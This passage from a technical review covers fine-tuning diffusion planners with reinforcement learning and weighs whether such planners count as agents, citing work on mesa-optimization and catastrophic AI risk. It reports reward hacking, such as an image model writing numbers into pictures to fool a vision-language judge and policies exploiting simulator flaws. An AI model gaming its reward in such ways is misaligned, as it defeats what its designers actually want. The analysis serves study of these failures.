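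The state of the combined process is (sₜ, aₜⁱ), where sₜ is the environment state at time t and aₜⁱ is the action sequence at that time and noise level i. The decision is the cleaner sequence aₜⁱ⁻¹. The environment state does not change until the sequence is clean. The robot then executes aₜ⁰, receives a reward and observes a new state, and the next sequence starts from fresh noise. With 20 noise levels, an episode of 100 control decisions becomes a chain of 2,000 steps.

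To assign credit along this chain, DPPO gives the step that ends at noise level i the advantage

Â = γ_dⁱ (Gₜ − V(sₜ))

Here Gₜ is the return from time t onward, with the usual discount for later rewards, and V is a critic's estimate for the state. The second discount, γ_d, gives less credit to steps that end while the sequence is still noisy. If γ_d = 0.9, a step that ends at level 9 gets 39 percent of the credit of the last step. The update then maximizes the average of

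min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

where ρ is the new probability of the step divided by the old one. With ε = 0.1, for example, raising the probability of a good step by more than 10 percent brings no further benefit in that round.

Ren and colleagues often fine-tune only the last few denoising steps and leave the earlier ones to a frozen copy of the original network. They also keep the sampling noise above a minimum during training, so the robot continues to try new actions.

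In simulation, DPPO exceeded 90 percent success on Transport, a task for two robot arms, although earlier work had suggested that policy gradients would be inefficient over such a long chain of denoising steps. With camera images as input, a Gaussian policy, which adds Gaussian noise to a single predicted action, stayed at its initial 0 percent on this task. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference partly to exploration. Each denoising step adds noise but also pulls the actions back toward the demonstrations, so the robot tries variations on plausible behaviour. This advantage depends on good pretraining, and DPPO explored no better than the Gaussian policy when trained from scratch.

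DPPO remains in wide use. *MoDex* (2026), a paper on grasping several objects with a robot hand, describes it as the main reinforcement learning method for fine-tuning diffusion policies.

### The same target as guidance

Fine-tuning often maximizes the expected return minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the original model. The reward-tilted distribution p_β maximizes the same quantity, so perfect fine-tuning and perfect guidance at the same β produce the same plans. The fine-tuned network has to predict

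ε_θ(τⁱ, i) = ε(τⁱ, i) − σᵢ∇Vᵢ(τⁱ)

where ε is the original prediction and Vᵢ is the exact guide for noisy plans. Guidance adds the last term during sampling, and fine-tuning builds it into the network.

The simplest way to train toward this target is reward-weighted regression, which repeats ordinary diffusion training on the model's own samples but weights each one by exp(βJ). With unlimited samples and a flexible enough network, one round gives p_β, and k rounds give the distribution for kβ. But at high β, a few samples carry most of the weight. Black and colleagues found that DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression on every task where they compared the two.

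Neither DDPO nor DPPO includes the KL penalty in its basic objective. Clipping limits each update but not the total distance from the original model, so the strength of optimization depends on when training stops.

With or without the penalty, the designer sets the strength during training. Raising or lowering it later means training again or loading a saved checkpoint. There is also no guide to switch off, so removing the objective requires the original weights. If these are available, a sampler can mix the two networks' predictions:

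ε + w(ε_θ − ε)

This makes the guidance strength w adjustable again, but it needs two networks and is generally inexact when w is not 0 or 1. Multiplying an exact guide by w is generally inexact for the same values.

In return, planning takes one ordinary sampling pass, without guide gradients. Distillation can shorten this pass. In *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) repeatedly halve the number of denoising steps in a trained planner until one remains. They then use the planner as a policy, taking the first action of each plan, and train it further against a critic. They report higher returns than earlier methods, though their system also changes how the robot explores.

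### Why the noise schedule matters

Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, showed that adding a KL penalty is not enough to reach the tilted distribution. The natural penalty for a diffusion model compares whole denoising paths, given their starting noise τᴺ. The best fine-tuned sampler under this penalty produces

p*(τᴺ, τ⁰) = p(τᴺ, τ⁰) exp(βJ(τ⁰)) / E[exp(βJ) | τᴺ]

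The denominator causes the problem. Fine-tuning can change how the sampler denoises each starting noise but not how often it draws that noise, so fine-tuning tilts the plans from each starting noise separately.

Suppose there are two equally likely starting noises, A and B, and two kinds of plan. Good plans have return 1, bad plans have return 0, and each kind makes up half of the prior. If exp(β) = 9 (β ≈ 2.2), the tilted distribution should contain 90 percent good plans.

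| Good plans from A and B before fine-tuning | Good plans from A and B afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | 99% and 50% | 74% |
| 50% and 50% | 90% and 90% | 90% |

In the first row, the sampler is deterministic and fine-tuning has no effect. Only the sampler in the last row reaches the target, because its starting noise is independent of the finished plan.

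Domingo-Enrich and colleagues therefore use a memoryless noise schedule, which adds so much fresh noise early in sampling that the result no longer depends on the starting point, then reduces the added noise to zero as the sample becomes clean. The original sampler of Ho and colleagues has this memoryless property in the limit of many small steps. Flow models and models that use fast deterministic samplers do not, so they need a different sampler during fine-tuning. Afterwards they can return to deterministic sampling and still produce the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, within the family of samplers they consider, only fine-tuning with the memoryless schedule allows a later switch to any other sampler.

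Adjoint matching runs the memoryless sampler and computes the gradient of the reward at the finished sample. It then carries this gradient backward along the path using the derivatives of the original model, and fits the change in the network to the result by least squares. Unlike DDPO, it needs a differentiable reward. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested it on image generation and report that the samples remained diverse.

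*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) gives a version of the loss for other noise schedules. By the argument above, the optimum of this loss generally differs from the tilted distribution unless the schedule also makes the final sample independent of the starting noise.

### An objective behind a text input

Flow-based robot policies add another difficulty for policy gradients, because the probability of an action is hard to compute. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) avoids computing it. This vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections.

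A value network first learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. An action's advantage is positive if the robot then progresses faster than the network predicted. If the advantage exceeds a task-specific threshold, training adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label. The model learns to imitate all the data, good and bad, and at run time the controller adds "Advantage: positive" to the input.

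The model can also apply classifier-free guidance, conditioned on the positive label. Amin and colleagues normally use a guidance weight of ω = 1, which requires no second prediction. At this weight, if a fraction f of the actions in a situation are positive, conditioning moves the policy by a KL of at most log(1/f), or 1.2 when f = 0.3. A stricter threshold allows a larger shift, but the designer has to set the threshold before training. At run time one can still change the label or raise ω. Amin and colleagues warn that high guidance weights can push actions to the extremes of their range and make the robot aggressive, and they got good results more easily by adjusting the threshold.

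The full training procedure more than doubled successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come partly from the new data and corrections. Advantage conditioning did significantly better than a policy gradient method related to DPPO when both used the same robot data, which is better evidence that the conditioning itself helps.

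### Reinforcement learning on the starting noise

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves the diffusion policy's weights unchanged. Its method, DSRL, trains a second policy to choose the starting noise, which a deterministic sampler turns into an action. DSRL treats the diffusion model as part of the environment, so the second policy outputs a noise vector w and receives a new state and a reward. Training never has to differentiate through the denoising steps.

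Different noise vectors can lead to nearly the same action, so learning the value of each separately would waste experience. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026), which uses DSRL for a robot moving among people, describes a remedy that uses two critics. One learns the value of actions, and the other learns the value of noise vectors from the first. The robot can then estimate the value of an untried noise vector if that vector leads to a familiar action.

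In principle, this approach can reach the tilted distribution exactly by drawing the noise w from the usual Gaussian density multiplied by exp(βJ(G(w))), where G(w) is the plan the sampler makes from w. But DSRL commonly uses soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness but does not by itself penalize noise that is unlikely under the Gaussian. Training therefore targets a different distribution, and extreme noise may produce actions unlike the recorded ones.

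The objective stays in the noise policy, so a designer can remove it by drawing Gaussian noise again. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) simplifies the method further by searching for one fixed noise vector to use in every situation. The paper reports that DSRL fails when applied directly to the large action spaces of vision-language-action models, and that it must instead repeat the same noise across the time steps of an action sequence. Using a single vector avoids training a network, but with a deterministic sampler it allows only one action for each observation. *OGPO* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning all the weights, strengthens DSRL by adding best-of-N selection and imitation of successful attempts.

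### One fine-tuned planner per objective

Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, fine-tune a separate copy of a diffusion planner for each objective and combine the copies during sampling. They use direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of trajectories and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, compared with the original model. The weights on the objectives sum to 1, and the combined prediction is

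ε̂ = w₁ε₁ + … + w_Kε_K

If each copy samples from p(τ)exp(βJₖ(τ)), up to normalization, then raising each density to the power of its weight wₖ and multiplying the results gives p(τ)exp(β∑wₖJₖ(τ)). As with sums of guides, adding the copies' predictions matches this product exactly only for clean plans. The preference labels record only which trajectory had the higher return, not by how much, so each copy's implicit reward can differ from Jₖ.

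A user can change the balance between objectives without retraining, and a new objective needs only one more copy. The overall strength stays fixed because the weights sum to 1. Adding the original planner to the mixture with weight w₀ would reduce the strength to (1 − w₀)β, though Li and colleagues do not test this.

Li and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible trade-offs, such as speed against energy use, each method's results covered. Among methods trained without preference weights, TORA covered the most on three of four locomotion tasks and nearly matched the best on the fourth. In tests with a safety limit, TORA and OASIS, an earlier diffusion method, both stayed within the limit on all six tasks. TORA's reward was at least as high as OASIS's on four of these tasks but much lower on the other two (0.42 against 0.76 and 0.16 against 0.60). Li and colleagues chose the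 weights for each task by trying several and keeping the best safe result, so a user would also need a way to test candidate weights.

| Method | Location of the objective | Possible adjustments after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | Separate guide | Change the guide or its scale, or switch it off |
| DDPO, DPPO, adjoint matching | Denoiser's weights | Restore old weights or mix the two networks |
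| π∗0.6 | Model's weights, selected by a text label | Change the label or the guidance weight |
| DSRL | Separate noise policy | Return to Gaussian noise |
| TORA | One set of weights per objective | Change the balance between objectives |

### Over-optimization and lost variety

Fine-tuning can exploit errors in a reward just as guidance can. When Black and colleagues rewarded images that compress badly, the generator eventually produced pure noise. When they rewarded it for showing the right number of animals, as judged by a vision-language model, it learned to write the number into the picture. One image had text resembling "sixx" above eight turtles. In another test, they trained on one learned score and checked the results with a second, which began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations for the prompt "four wolves in the park". They had no general remedy, and for their illustrations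 they chose the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated.

A related risk is loss of variety, which *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses. Without a KL penalty, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring outputs. Milder drift can appear earlier. When Black and colleagues trained a model for agreement with the prompt, nearly all of its images became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward did not specify this style. Some narrowing may be useful for a robot. Ren and colleagues tested DPPO on a task with two demonstrated routes and a reward for only one, and the policy gradually settled on the rewarded route.

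Fine-tuning in simulation can also exploit flaws in the simulator. After fine-tuning, Ren and colleagues' Gaussian policy attached a table leg in 88 percent of simulated attempts but in none on the real robot, where its movements were jittery. Adding an imitation loss to keep the policy closer to the demonstrations lowered simulated success to 53 percent but raised real success to 50 percent. The diffusion policy fine-tuned with DPPO succeeded in 16 of 20 real attempts without that loss.

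Direct comparisons between fine-tuning and guidance are rare. Black and colleagues compared DDPO with universal guidance, which applies the reward's gradient to a one-step estimate of the clean image, using 50 images of a wolf:

| Method | Aesthetic score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.95 | 4 seconds |
| Universal guidance | 6.14 | Almost 2 minutes |
| DDPO | 6.63 | 4 seconds |

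DDPO also needed 20,000 reward evaluations beforehand. At 4 seconds per image, generating those samples would take about 22 hours, so fine-tuning would save time only after roughly 700 images, or more if we include the time for the updates. The guidance settings were recommended for a different task, style transfer, and might not have been the best ones here. Black and colleagues also did not measure how far each method moved from the original model, so DDPO's higher score could reflect stronger optimization. A fairer test would compare both methods at the same KL divergence from it and judge the results with a separate reward.

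For robots, guidance and training can be compared only loosely. ReGuide's guidance raised success on the Transport task by about 4 points, to 51 percent, while DPPO exceeded 90 percent. The two studies started from different policies, and DPPO's policy was trained extensively in the simulator, with feedback on which attempts succeeded.

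## Which part of the system, if any, is an agent

Reinforcement learning papers usually call the controller an agent, but a diffusion planner has several parts, and the term could refer to any of them or to the whole system.

| Part | What it contributes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory prior | Knowledge of the world | The guide's gradient produces arrays that no robot could follow |
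| Guide | Preference | Plans imitate the recordings |
| Sampler | Selection | The guide can rate plans but has none to rate |
| Executor | Effect | The plan changes nothing in the world |
| Replanning loop | Response to feedback | The controller keeps to its plan after a slip or a push |

Knowledge of the world and preferences are not cleanly divided between the prior and the return predictor. The return predictor contains some knowledge of the world as well as a preference, and the prior can also contain preferences. Fine-tuning puts the preference into the same weights as the prior.

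The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the disagreement to the term's early days, citing a 1995 complaint by Wooldridge and Jennings. Their "weak notion" of agency requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment and goal-directed initiative, all of which leave much to interpretation. Five other definitions are precise enough to apply to each part of the system, although the works they come from do not discuss diffusion planners.

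### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a system as an agent when treating it as one helps to predict what it does. Under what he calls the intentional stance, the observer assumes that the system has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Under the physical stance, the observer predicts the system's behavior from its construction and the laws of physics.

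*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the difference with Dennett's examples. Physics predicts a falling stone's path better than the assumption that the stone wants to reach the ground, which does not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the descriptions "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

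The intentional stance works well for a maze planner like Diffuser, because anyone who knows the goal can predict roughly where the ball will end up without inspecting the model's weights. It works less well in unfamiliar situations. In Giaretta and colleagues' mazes with added obstacles, Diffuser collided in every run. An observer could have predicted this better by assuming that Diffuser repeats its training data.

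Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison into a probability. They calculate how likely a system's actions y are, given its observations x, under two mixtures of hypotheses. The devices in M_d map inputs directly to outputs, while the agents in M_g choose actions that maximize some utility function, with occasional mistakes. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / [M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)]

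The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle's goal is one of the balloons, while under the device hypotheses, its next move depends on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. The table lists the negative log likelihood under each explanation, where lower means a better fit.

| Movement | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
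|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| To a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 | Almost 1 |
| Random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The probability depends on behaviour and on the observer's choice of hypotheses, not on how the system computes its actions. Orseau and colleagues point out that the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo strongly invites the intentional stance even without tree search. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. By the same reasoning, an unguided planner that has learned from experts would probably count as an agent.

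Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how much better than chance a goal predicts the system's actions. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with n options, it is

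MEG = max_β E[log π_β(a | s)] + log n

The average is over the situations s the system meets and the actions a it takes. The policy π_β chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βU(s, a)), where U(s, a) is the action's expected utility. For longer tasks, the measure adds up the terms for all decisions, and U also depends on later choices.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting policy π_β does the same, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese has the maximum MEG for two options, log 2 ≈ 0.69.

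For a single decision whose outcome is certain, π_β is the reward-tilted distribution with a uniform prior over actions, so MEG is directly related to the inverse temperature β. Suppose an exact sampler starts from random motion, and its guide gives 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. MEG is 0 at β = 0, 0.19 at β = 1.39 and 0.65 at β = 5, and it approaches 0.69 as β grows.

Rescaling the utility or reversing its sign does not change MEG, so by this measure a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as goal-directed as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would give the first mouse a negative score.

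Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) depends on which variables the utility functions cover. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so a useful measurement of a planner has to concern outcomes, such as the positions it reaches. Computing MEG also requires running different policies in the environment. MacDermott and colleagues tested it only on a 4 × 10 grid and warn that it may be intractable in high-dimensional settings, which would include most robots.

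### Searching for high-scoring plans

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its algorithm rather than its behaviour. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. An optimizer under this definition need not be an agent in every other sense.

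Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimizers. Best-of-N selection clearly qualifies, with the critic's score as its objective. Gradient guidance very probably qualifies too, with J as its objective, although the sampler draws from a distribution instead of picking the best plan. That difference is a strong objection when β is close to zero, but it weakens as β grows and high-scoring plans make up more of the samples.

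An unguided model has no J, and it doesn't maximize plausibility either. Its network supplies the gradient of log p, but the fresh noise added during sampling prevents the sampler from maximizing log p. In the earlier example with 400 Gaussian numbers, almost no sample comes near the most probable plan.

A fine-tuned model is harder to classify. The training process is an optimizer because it searches for weights that earn high returns. Whether the trained network also searches depends on the algorithm it has learned, and its plans alone are not enough to determine this. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that does its own searching a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the training objective. In a guided planner, by contrast, the designers built the search and chose which network supplies J.

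### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their causal models contain ordinary variables, such as the action, the resulting position and the utility in one episode, and mechanism variables, which set the rules connecting them: the policy, the effect of actions on position, and the utility of each position. An action is a decision if the policy responds to changes in the utility rule, but stops responding when actions no longer have an effect. The system needs a way to learn about the changes, such as repeated trials.

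In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to move left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The mouse could be replaced with a diffusion planner that has learned from random moves on this ice and whose guide gives 1 to plans that end on the right and 0 to the rest. At β = 3, an exact sampler would choose "right" 73 percent of the time. The ice might then reverse, so that "right" leads left three times out of four.

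| Planner | Chooses "right", before and after | Reaches the right square, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen prior | 73%, 73% | 61%, 39% |
| Same guide with a correct simulator | 73%, 27% | 61%, 61% |

The frozen prior keeps generating the old plans, whereas the planner with the simulator adapts once something updates the simulator. If an engineer does this by hand, the engineer is part of the system that adapts.

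Replanning does not help the frozen prior. After a slip, the loop observes the new position and makes a new plan, but it uses the same model of the ice. The response to feedback belongs to a fixed policy, which assigns the same probabilities to actions whenever the planner is in the same state. (A model that also receives a history of past observations might infer the reversal from them, if its training data contained similar changes.)

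A frozen planner can respond to a new goal, as an agent would, but it does not meet the full definition of an agent. If the designer swaps in a guide that rewards the left square, the planner chooses "left" 73 percent of the time. Now suppose the final position becomes random whatever the planner does. A planner with a correct simulator would then choose "left" and "right" equally often for either goal. The frozen planner keeps moving toward whichever goal it has, because its model still connects actions with positions. Its action is therefore not a decision in the sense of Kenton and colleagues.

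MEG does not detect the difference. The frozen planner scores 0.11 both before and after the ice reverses, because its actions remain equally predictable from the goal. In the signed version of MEG, the score changes only in sign.

### Counting retraining as part of the system

Kenton and colleagues accept that most trained policies are not agents by their definition. They give the example of a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The existing thermostat does not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one, so the thermostat and its creation process together are an agent. Similarly, a policy and its training process together are an agent.

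The effect of retraining a diffusion planner depends on the new recordings. If they contain random moves on the reversed ice, the guided planner chooses "right" 27 percent of the time, the same rate as the planner with the correct simulator. If they come from demonstrators who have learned to cope with the reversal, even an unguided model changes its moves, but the demonstrators did the adapting rather than the model.

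Retraining can also make a policy worse, as it did when Diffuser learned from Zhou and colleagues' damaged robot, which was walking poorly. The theorem behind the causal test assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, and this system responded far from optimally.

MacDermott and colleagues criticize the test because its result depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. The same mouse counts as an agent in a model with these labels but not in an equivalent model without them. Kenton and colleagues themselves say the classification depends on which variables the model includes.

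"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a system with an actor and a critic. The critic's objective is to predict rewards accurately, and the actor's is to choose actions that the critic scores highly. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, neither of which has the reward itself as its objective. A coarser model with only the action, the state and the reward contains one agent that pursues reward. A guided planner has a similar structure, with the guide as the critic and the sampler as the actor. Training the guide for accuracy is therefore not evidence against the system as a whole steering toward reward.

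### Demonstrators' aims in the prior

An unguided model can produce goal-directed plans if the people or controllers in its recordings pursued goals. Suppose the environment is deterministic, and write u(τ) for the distribution of trajectories under random motion. Let the demonstrators follow each trajectory with probability proportional to u(τ)exp(β_d J_d(τ)), where J_d describes what they wanted and β_d how consistently they pursued it. A perfect trajectory prior is equal to this distribution, and adding a guide J gives

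p_β(τ) ∝ u(τ) exp(β_d J_d(τ) + βJ(τ))

The demonstrators' aims and the guide enter the formula in the same way. Even without a guide (β = 0), sampling still favours plans with high J_d. If the demonstrators wanted what the guide rewards, the two strengths add; otherwise the guide must be strong enough to outweigh their preference. For example, a model that imitates the 80 percent mouse moves toward the cheese with odds of 4 to 1. If the guide gives a reward of 1 for moving away, β must exceed log 4 ≈ 1.39 before the model moves away more often than toward the cheese.

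An unguided model trained on experts can therefore generate exactly the same plans as a guided model trained on random motion. When this happens, behavioural tests cannot distinguish them, and at 80 percent both have a MEG of 0.19. Hubinger and colleagues' definition does distinguish them, because only the guided system contains an explicit J. Switching off the guide removes the designer's objective but not the demonstrators' aims.

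Real recordings often mix behaviour with several different aims. In Diffuser's maze data, each trip has a destination, but no one destination dominates the dataset. Inpainting a goal selects for trips that end there, and the purposeful movement comes from the prior.

### A plan without an executor

Definitions of agency disagree about a guided planner whose plan is never executed. MacDermott and colleagues prove that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is zero for any utility that the system's decisions cannot affect. Without execution, MEG is therefore zero for a utility that depends on the robot's position, however strong the guidance. MEG can still be high if the utility is the plan's predicted return, which the sampler affects.

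Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer does not require an effect on the world, so the sampler is still an optimizer when no robot executes the plan. The intentional stance can still help predict what the plan looks like, but there are no robot movements to predict. If an engineer reads the plan and follows it, the engineer replaces the executor and the plan does affect the world.

### Predicting collisions to avoid them

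Guided sampling can also be used for prediction. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, Zhao and Soatto (2025) trained a diffusion model on about 160,000 driving scenes to predict how other road users will move. Such models underestimate rare dangers like jaywalking. For each candidate plan of the car, Zhao and Soatto therefore steer some of the predictions toward a collision by favouring a small average distance between the car's plan and the predicted path of the closest road user.

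A separate rule-based planner chooses what the car does. It generates candidate plans with different speeds and lane positions, tests each against two ordinary predictions and eight guided ones, and picks the plan with the lowest average penalty. In simulated scenarios with jaywalkers and drivers running red lights, the planner scored 86.6 out of 100, compared with 79.5 when it used only ordinary predictions.

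With a single jaywalker, combining ordinary and guided predictions gave a score of 87.1, compared with 79.6 for ordinary predictions alone and 62.1 for guided ones alone. Guidance weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 all gave 87.1. Zhao and Soatto suggest that the prior keeps the guided predictions realistic, and that the planner's cost has an upper limit, so more extreme predictions may not change which plan it chooses.

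The sampler is an optimizer because it searches for predictions that score high on an explicit objective, which is to move road users and the car closer together. Within the whole system, this serves to make driving safer, because the planner avoids plans that lead to predicted collisions. Treating the imagined pedestrian as someone who wants to hit the car helps predict the guided sample, but not what the real pedestrian will do.

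The predictor also does not meet the causal definition, because it would keep generating the same kind of predictions if the planner's cost changed sign so that the car sought out collisions. The preference that governs the car is in the rule-based planner's cost function. A guide's objective can be the opposite of what the whole system achieves.

### The verdicts

The causal column assumes frozen weights except where the table mentions retraining.

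| System | Intentional stance | Agents and devices | Causal test | MEG | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, trained on random motion | Little use | Probably a device | No | Zero | No |
| Unguided, trained on experts | Useful | Probably an agent | No | Same as the experts' | None built in |
| Trained on random motion, then guided | Useful if β is high | Probably an agent if β is high | No | Rises with β | Yes |
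| Fine-tuned for return | Useful | Probably an agent | No | High if training succeeds | Unknown |
| Guided plan, never executed | Useful only for the plan | No actions to judge | No | Zero for outcomes in the world | Yes |
| Guided collision predictor | Useful only for imagined road users | Depends on which outputs count as actions | No | Depends on the chosen outcome | Yes |
| Guided planner with a correct, updated simulator | Useful | Probably an agent | Yes | Rises with β | Yes |
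| Guided planner with successful retraining | Useful | Probably an agent | Yes | Rises with β | Yes |

No single part of a diffusion planner is an agent under all five definitions. Internal search requires the guide, the sampler, and a prior that supplies the plans. Goal-directedness toward outcomes in the world also requires an executor, but it doesn't require a guide if the prior contains the demonstrators' aims. The causal definition also requires something, such as a training process or a person, to update the model of the world. None of the definitions strictly requires a replanning loop, but a robot that still reaches its goal after several pushes gives an observer much better evidence that it has a goal.

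## Arguments for calling the system a predictor or an agent

Guided planners count as agents under some formal definitions of agency but not others, and the informal arguments also conflict. Most of the informal arguments were made about language models or AI in general, so applying them to diffusion planners is an inference.

### The predictor argument

The case for calling a trajectory diffusion model a predictor has three premises:

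1. Training adjusted the model's weights only to predict the noise in recorded trajectories.
2. The objective comes from outside those weights, for example from a separate guide.
3. Setting the guidance scale to zero removes the objective and leaves a model that still generates plausible trajectories.

On this view, the model is still a predictor while the guide is running. Any goal belongs to what someone has attached to it.

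Some researchers reason in the same way about language models. They call such a model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. A model that writes a detective story, for example, generates both the detective and the thief. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats large language models as predictive models of the world. People can steer such a model toward many targets by conditioning, which means fixing something the model could observe and letting it predict the rest. Prompting does this, and Hubinger and colleagues also count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as conditioning. That method aims at the same reward-tilted distribution as guidance. By the same logic, a guided planner is a conditioned predictor that predicts what recorded trajectories would look like if they had gone well.

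*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a criterion that only partly supports this argument. It calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier that learns only to match its data has no such preference, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another does. An unguided diffusion model resembles the first classifier. If a guide gives some plans a return of 1 and the rest 0, setting β to log 2 ≈ 0.69 doubles the relative weight of the favoured plans. Any β above zero creates a preference, even though the diffusion model's own weights have not changed.

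The argument's main weakness is that its premises are about the network, but the whole control loop moves the robot. A chess program picks moves in order to win, even though the list of legal moves it picks from favours neither side. A defender can restrict the conclusion to the network. That narrower claim is true, and in practice it means a designer can change the planner's aim without retraining the model, but it doesn't settle what to call the planner.

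Setting the guidance scale to zero also leaves in place any aims that the demonstrators had. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem for language models, arguing that because people pursue goals, a model that imitates their writing also imitates goal-directed behaviour. On the simulator view, however, the aims belong to the simulated person, and the same network trained on other recordings would reproduce the opposite aims equally well. Distinguishing the network from the person it simulates is useful for language models, because a new prompt can replace one character with another. The distinction matters less for a controller whose demonstrators all did the same task, because every plan then imitates the same kind of demonstrator, and the demonstrators' aims affect every movement of the robot.

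The argument does not cover fine-tuned planners, because their training includes the reward. Extending it to them would require treating fine-tuning as conditioning, which does not work for DDPO and DPPO because their basic objectives have no KL penalty. Even for language models, Hubinger and colleagues are unsure that prediction is the best framework for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

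### The agent argument

The opposing argument starts from the running controller:

1. The controller executes the first action of a plan that it has generated.
2. A higher predicted return makes the controller more likely to generate or select a plan.
3. A system that chooses actions because of their predicted results is an agent.

If these premises are true, it does not matter what the parts learned to do in training.

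Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool calculates which action would maximize some quantity, then displays that action with its likely consequences and some alternatives. An agent does the same calculation, then executes the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores routes and leaves the driving to the user. In Diffuser's algorithm, lines 3 to 10 do the calculation and line 11 executes the first action, which makes Diffuser an agent by Karnofsky's definition. If line 11 printed the plan instead, Diffuser would be a tool.

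Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would only estimate how probable an answer to a question is, but they warn that a user could turn it into an agent. The user would ask what to do to achieve a goal, act on the answer, and include the resulting observations in the next question. Receding-horizon control is a loop of this kind. Bengio and colleagues say an agent needs affordances (actions it can take), goal-directedness and intelligence. In a guided planner, the robot provides the affordances, the guide provides the goal-directedness, and the trajectory prior provides much of the intelligence.

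Bengio and colleagues expect an agent to have a persistent state that stores its goals. Diffuser's goal persists in the guide, not in the diffusion model. The guide stays the same from one plan to the next, although Diffuser discards each plan after one action and starts again from noise. The goal also counts even though a designer chose it. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and its programmers gave it that preference.

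A stronger objection is that the controller responds to predicted results rather than actual ones. A frozen planner keeps choosing the same actions after their effects reverse, so it fails the causal definition of agency. One can reply that an action based on a false belief still has an aim, as when a person presses a disconnected light switch to turn on the light. This reply works for a single decision, but the person would stop pressing the switch after a few failures, while the frozen planner would continue indefinitely.

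The premise about predicted return also holds only to a degree. Suppose the prior gives one action a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent, and the guide predicts returns of 0 and 1 for them respectively. An exact sampler then chooses the rarer action with a probability of 11 percent at β = 0.1 and 94 percent at β = 5. At the lower setting, the controller acts almost as it would without a guide, so calling it an agent because of the guide explains very little of its behaviour. The agent argument should therefore treat agency as a matter of degree, as Bengio and colleagues do.

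### The interchangeability argument

Perhaps the dispute is only about words:

1. The reward-tilted distribution solves both an inference problem and a control problem.
2. A controller that samples from it therefore behaves in the same way under either description.
3. If two descriptions imply the same behaviour, choosing between them states no further fact.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report on advanced AI in general, gives a different reason to be wary of the word "agent". Drexler observes that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as the mind of a rational agent that maximizes utility. This abstraction began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. Drexler instead asks how people develop AI systems, what tasks the systems perform and what they will make possible. The first two questions have uncontroversial answers for a diffusion planner, which learned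 from recordings and supplies trajectories that a controller can execute. One can give these answers without deciding whether the planner is an agent.

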